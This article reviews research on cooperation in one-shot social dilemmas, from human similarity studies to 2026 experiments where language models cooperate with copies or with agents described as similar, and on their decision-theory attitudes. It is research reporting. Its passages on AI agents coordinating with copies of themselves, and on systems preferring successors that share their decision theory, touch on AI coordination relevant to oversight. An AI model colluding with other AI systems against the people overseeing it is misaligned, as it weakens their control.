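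Fairness can't explain most of the cooperation. Someone who wants to repay kindness has the best reason to cooperate when she knows that her opponent has already cooperated, yet only 16 per cent of players cooperated in that case. Other motives are harder to exclude. People may cooperate out of a habit formed in daily life, where they usually have to decide whether to trust someone before seeing what that person does, and often meet again. They may also want to look cooperative, or to think of themselves as cooperative, and may find that wish easier to give up once they know exactly what they would lose by cooperating. People with higher general intelligence also tend to cooperate less in one-shot dilemmas, which fits poorly with the idea that cooperators have followed a subtle argument.

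### Similarity, liking and projection

The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory treats perceived similarity as the main cause of cooperation. Encyclopedia.pub traces the theory to his 2009 paper *Friend or Foe* and says it predicts that people cooperate when they think their opponent is similar enough to them, with the threshold depending on the game's payoffs. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis that tests the theory, defines similarity as the probability that the partner will make the same choice as oneself. With that definition, comparing expected payoffs gives the threshold derived earlier, which is 5/7 in the standard game. Fischer's theory therefore predicts that people will choose as the superrational calculation recommends.

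Fischer found that people who saw each other as similar were more likely to cooperate. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* extends the idea to three one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. Players first met a stranger briefly. How similar they perceived the stranger to be, together with the payoffs, accounted for their choices. Chicken is a useful addition because similarity matters there for a different reason. A driver who expects the other to act as she does should swerve, while one who expects the opposite can safely drive straight.

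These results show that people cooperate more with those they see as similar to themselves, but people also tend to like and trust those who resemble them. A friendly meeting may therefore raise both kindness and correlation, two of the three reasons to cooperate described earlier. Fischer's theory makes a prediction that could separate the two. It implies that the effect of similarity depends on the payoffs, so a given rise in similarity should matter a great deal if it takes a player over the threshold for cooperating and very little if it leaves her far below it. If people were simply kinder to those who resemble them, we would have no particular reason to expect a jump at that threshold.

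A further difficulty is *projection*, the tendency to assume that others will choose as we do. It leads cooperators to expect more cooperation than defectors do. Superrational reasoning could produce the same pattern, but under projection the expectation may come after the decision. A player could decide to cooperate because she thinks it is right, then suppose that most people would agree with her. To find out which came first, an experimenter would have to ask players, before they decide, what they would expect the other player to do if they cooperated and if they defected. The superrational reason to cooperate depends on the difference between those two answers.

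Random pairing doesn't make cooperators more likely to meet each other, whatever people expect. Suppose 37 per cent of a large population cooperate in the standard game. Cooperators and defectors both meet a cooperator 37 per cent of the time, so cooperators average 1.11 and defectors 2.48. A player's choice may still be evidence about how many people like her cooperate, as Oesterheld argued, but she shouldn't expect her partner's choice to match hers more often than that shared tendency implies.

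### Language models defect by default

Language models make it possible to vary what a player knows about her opponent much more precisely, and researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it chooses. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, began with games in which the models had no special information about each other. They used four:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator
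- a public goods game, in which each of three players can keep 1 unit or put it in a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5 and gain by slightly undercutting each other
- a trust game, in which both players can get 10, but if the first one cooperates, the second can take 20 and leave the first with nothing.

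The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had it play against every possible combination of opponents.

All the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the group averaged 0.07. Most of the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. This doesn't seem to have been out of goodwill, since GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

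The instructions, like Hofstadter's letter, gave the players little reason to think that the others would reason as they did, so these figures don't show that the models reject the symmetry argument.

### What happens when a model learns that its opponent is similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave the models that reason. They used the same prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They explained that the percentage described how similarly the two agents reasoned about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that both had the same information. They tested nine models, ten times at each level.

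| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps from none to 100%, which it reaches at a similarity of 60–80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs over several levels and reaches 100% in the same range |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also climbs from none to 100%, in the same range |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to none |
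| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, with a slow rise |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one added sentence about similarity, six models switched from consistently defecting to consistently cooperating.

The turning point is close to the calculated threshold. In this version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. If the two choices are tied with probability t, a cooperator can expect to get back 2t, so cooperating is better when t is above 1/2. If the percentage is instead the total probability that the choices match, the general formula gives a threshold of 3/4. Some models calculated the first threshold. They usually assumed that an agent who didn't copy their choice would reason independently and defect, though a few assumed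 that it would do the opposite.

Kundu and colleagues checked this by raising the benefit of cooperating from 2 to 5 while leaving the cost at 1, which lowered the threshold for t from 1/2 to 1/5. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost all the time once similarity reached between 10 and 30 per cent. Giving Gemini more time to reason also made its switch to cooperation sharper and brought it closer to the calculated threshold of 50 per cent.

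A second model checked the written reasoning for seventeen kinds of justification. Self-interest was prominent at every level of similarity. Superrational arguments became steadily more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces a model's answer, but here the behaviour changes with the payoffs as the reasoning would suggest.

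The symmetry argument can lead to defection. When Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini were each told that their opponent was 100 per cent similar, each reasoned that defection was the dominant choice, that the opponent would reach the same conclusion, and that both would therefore defect. As Spohn pointed out, similarity alone doesn't favour mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

### Evidence or just a label?

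If the models cooperated only because similarity is evidence of the other player's choice, they should ignore similarity that is no evidence of that choice. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling the models what the similarity score was supposedly based on. The stated sources were questions about Newcomb's problem or moral choices, personality tests, and, in two cases, sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls, which carry no information about how anyone plays.

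The source of the similarity score made surprisingly little difference. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely disregarded scores based on random sequences, and even they sometimes cooperated when the coins or dice gave a score of 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

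People also respond to irrelevant similarities. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Wording also affected some of the AI models. When the researchers described the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Gemini's choices hardly changed. Some of the cooperation therefore seems to be a response to the word "similar", and a careful evidential reasoner would not respond that way.

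The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, different models' answers often disagreed. When the models received similarity scores based on that disagreement, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points each. When each model instead read another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, it usually gave a high score. This mistake raised the average to 1.62 points because enough models made it.

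If DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini both learn that they are 90 per cent similar, DeepSeek cooperates and GPT-5.4 mini defects, so DeepSeek gets 0 and GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. The similarity score might accurately summarise how often the two agree about science or ethics and still be useless as a guide to this choice. A model that expects others to reason as it does can be exploited by any model that doesn't, so cooperating with similar agents is safe only if the model has some skill at predicting them.

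### Playing against copies

A model could avoid this danger by cooperating only with copies of itself, if it could reliably recognise them. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave when told that they are facing a copy. Two models played twenty rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put in a pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the two shared it equally. In one condition, the instructions described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other, they falsely gave the opponent the model's own name. GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

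Telling the models they were playing themselves changed how much they contributed, but not always in the same direction. When both players were instructed to maximise their own points, GPT-4o and Sonnet each contributed about 3 points more per round if they were told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed about 2 points less. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions and stopped asking the models for reasons or reminding them each round whom they were playing. For GPT-4o with selfish instructions, the increase shrank from about 3 points to 0.15.

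In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. Knowing that the others were copies led Sonnet to contribute up to 2.5 points more when it was instructed to favour the common good, but made no significant difference when it was instructed to be selfish. The game was repeated, which gives players ordinary reasons to cooperate early on, so this experiment is a weaker test of acausal reasoning than a single round would be. The models seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves, and Long and Teplica are unsure why knowing this affected them.

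*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, separated the effect of the opponent's identity from the effect of expecting it to choose alike. Across more than 200,000 decisions, the seven models studied cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy whose choices were correlated. Their apparent loyalty to copies was therefore a response to the expected correlation. This is the result one would hope for under both EDT and superrationality, and it is the clearest evidence that models cooperate because they expect others to think alike. But the result comes from averages, and the paper also found large differences between model families, some of which responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

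Knowing that the other player is a copy helps only in some games. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies do well when they need to make the same choice, because they tend to settle on the same obvious option. They do badly when they need to make different choices, because nothing in the situation determines which of them should do what. Hofstadter's answer to the Platonia dilemma was for each player to break the symmetry by rolling a die, but the models seldom found any way to break it. Success was also fragile, since DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small model, did well in nearly every kind of game with two options but in only one kind with three.

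Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. When Kundu and colleagues gave models a similarity score for each of two other players in a public goods game, only Gemini still cooperated at a high rate. DeepSeek's and Gemma's cooperation rates never exceeded 42 per cent, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Some of the models may have focused on the case in which both other players copy Row's choice. If each copies it independently with probability 1/2, both do so only a quarter of the time.

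### Attitude and skill

We can't tell from a model's choice in a game whether it disagrees with evidential reasoning or fails to apply it. GPT-5.4 mini may be following causal decision theory (CDT) correctly when it defects against an opponent that is 100 per cent similar. When Gemini cooperates on the basis of a coin toss, it favours the evidential approach but applies it badly.

Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues built a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to measure models' capabilities and attitudes separately. The capability questions, such as what an evidential decision theorist would do in a given case, have a single answer that all experts would accept. Experts disagree on the attitude questions, such as what one *should* do against an exact copy of oneself. A model can do well on the capability questions and still take either side on the attitude questions.

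Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have attitudes closer to evidential decision theory (EDT), and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Studies of humans found the opposite pattern, with more intelligent people cooperating less, but those studies measured behaviour, while the model studies measured opinions. More recent models often prefer functional decision theory (FDT) to both EDT and causal decision theory. When asked a hundred times which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT every time.

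Further training may not continue a trend seen among existing models, because some kinds of training reward defection even between copies. Suppose a model plays the standard game sixteen times, and the trainer scores each attempt by its average payoff against the other fifteen. If half the attempts cooperate, each cooperating attempt meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages 1.4, while each defecting attempt meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 3.1. The trainer reinforces the attempts with higher scores, so defection spreads until every attempt defects and gets 1, although each would have got 3 if all had cooperated.

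This kind of training can change a model's opinions as well as its play. Kimi K2.6 was trained this way in games where it was told that the other player was an identical copy. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On 130 attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The training games were close to a textbook twin dilemma, and ordinary training may have a much weaker effect. Developers could also train directly for the attitudes they want.

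### Who is trying to influence this, and why

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen had proposed an experiment of this kind in a request for research funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. They want to find out what makes AI systems favour one decision theory over another, and to persuade AI companies to consider this. They think that systems that follow CDT, or that reason badly about these problems, would be worse at cooperating and easier to exploit. They also think the work is urgent, because an agent that follows CDT will prefer successors that also follow it, and because people who know little about decision theory may adopt the views of the AI systems they consult.

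The team says it wants people and AI systems to be able to reflect carefully before any theory becomes entrenched, rather than to convert every system to EDT. It accepts that a company might have good reason to train particular systems towards CDT to make them easier to control. Thomas Larsen, one of the project's funders, called the project very promising but warned that the subject is so difficult that the team might make no progress, and that any progress might not help.

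In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde proposes comparing the arrangements that designers can build around agents, as *CoopEval* did, which relies less on how the agents reason. When Tewolde and colleagues let the same models sign binding contracts, the models achieved 80 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with about 70 per cent when they could delegate the choice to a mediator and about 59 per cent when they played the game repeatedly. Similarity scores can do as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, but the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Kundu and colleagues found that models achieved about 80 per cent when they judged their likeness from each other's explanations on a personality test, but only about 2 per cent when the score was based on how often their answers to Humanity's Last Exam agreed.
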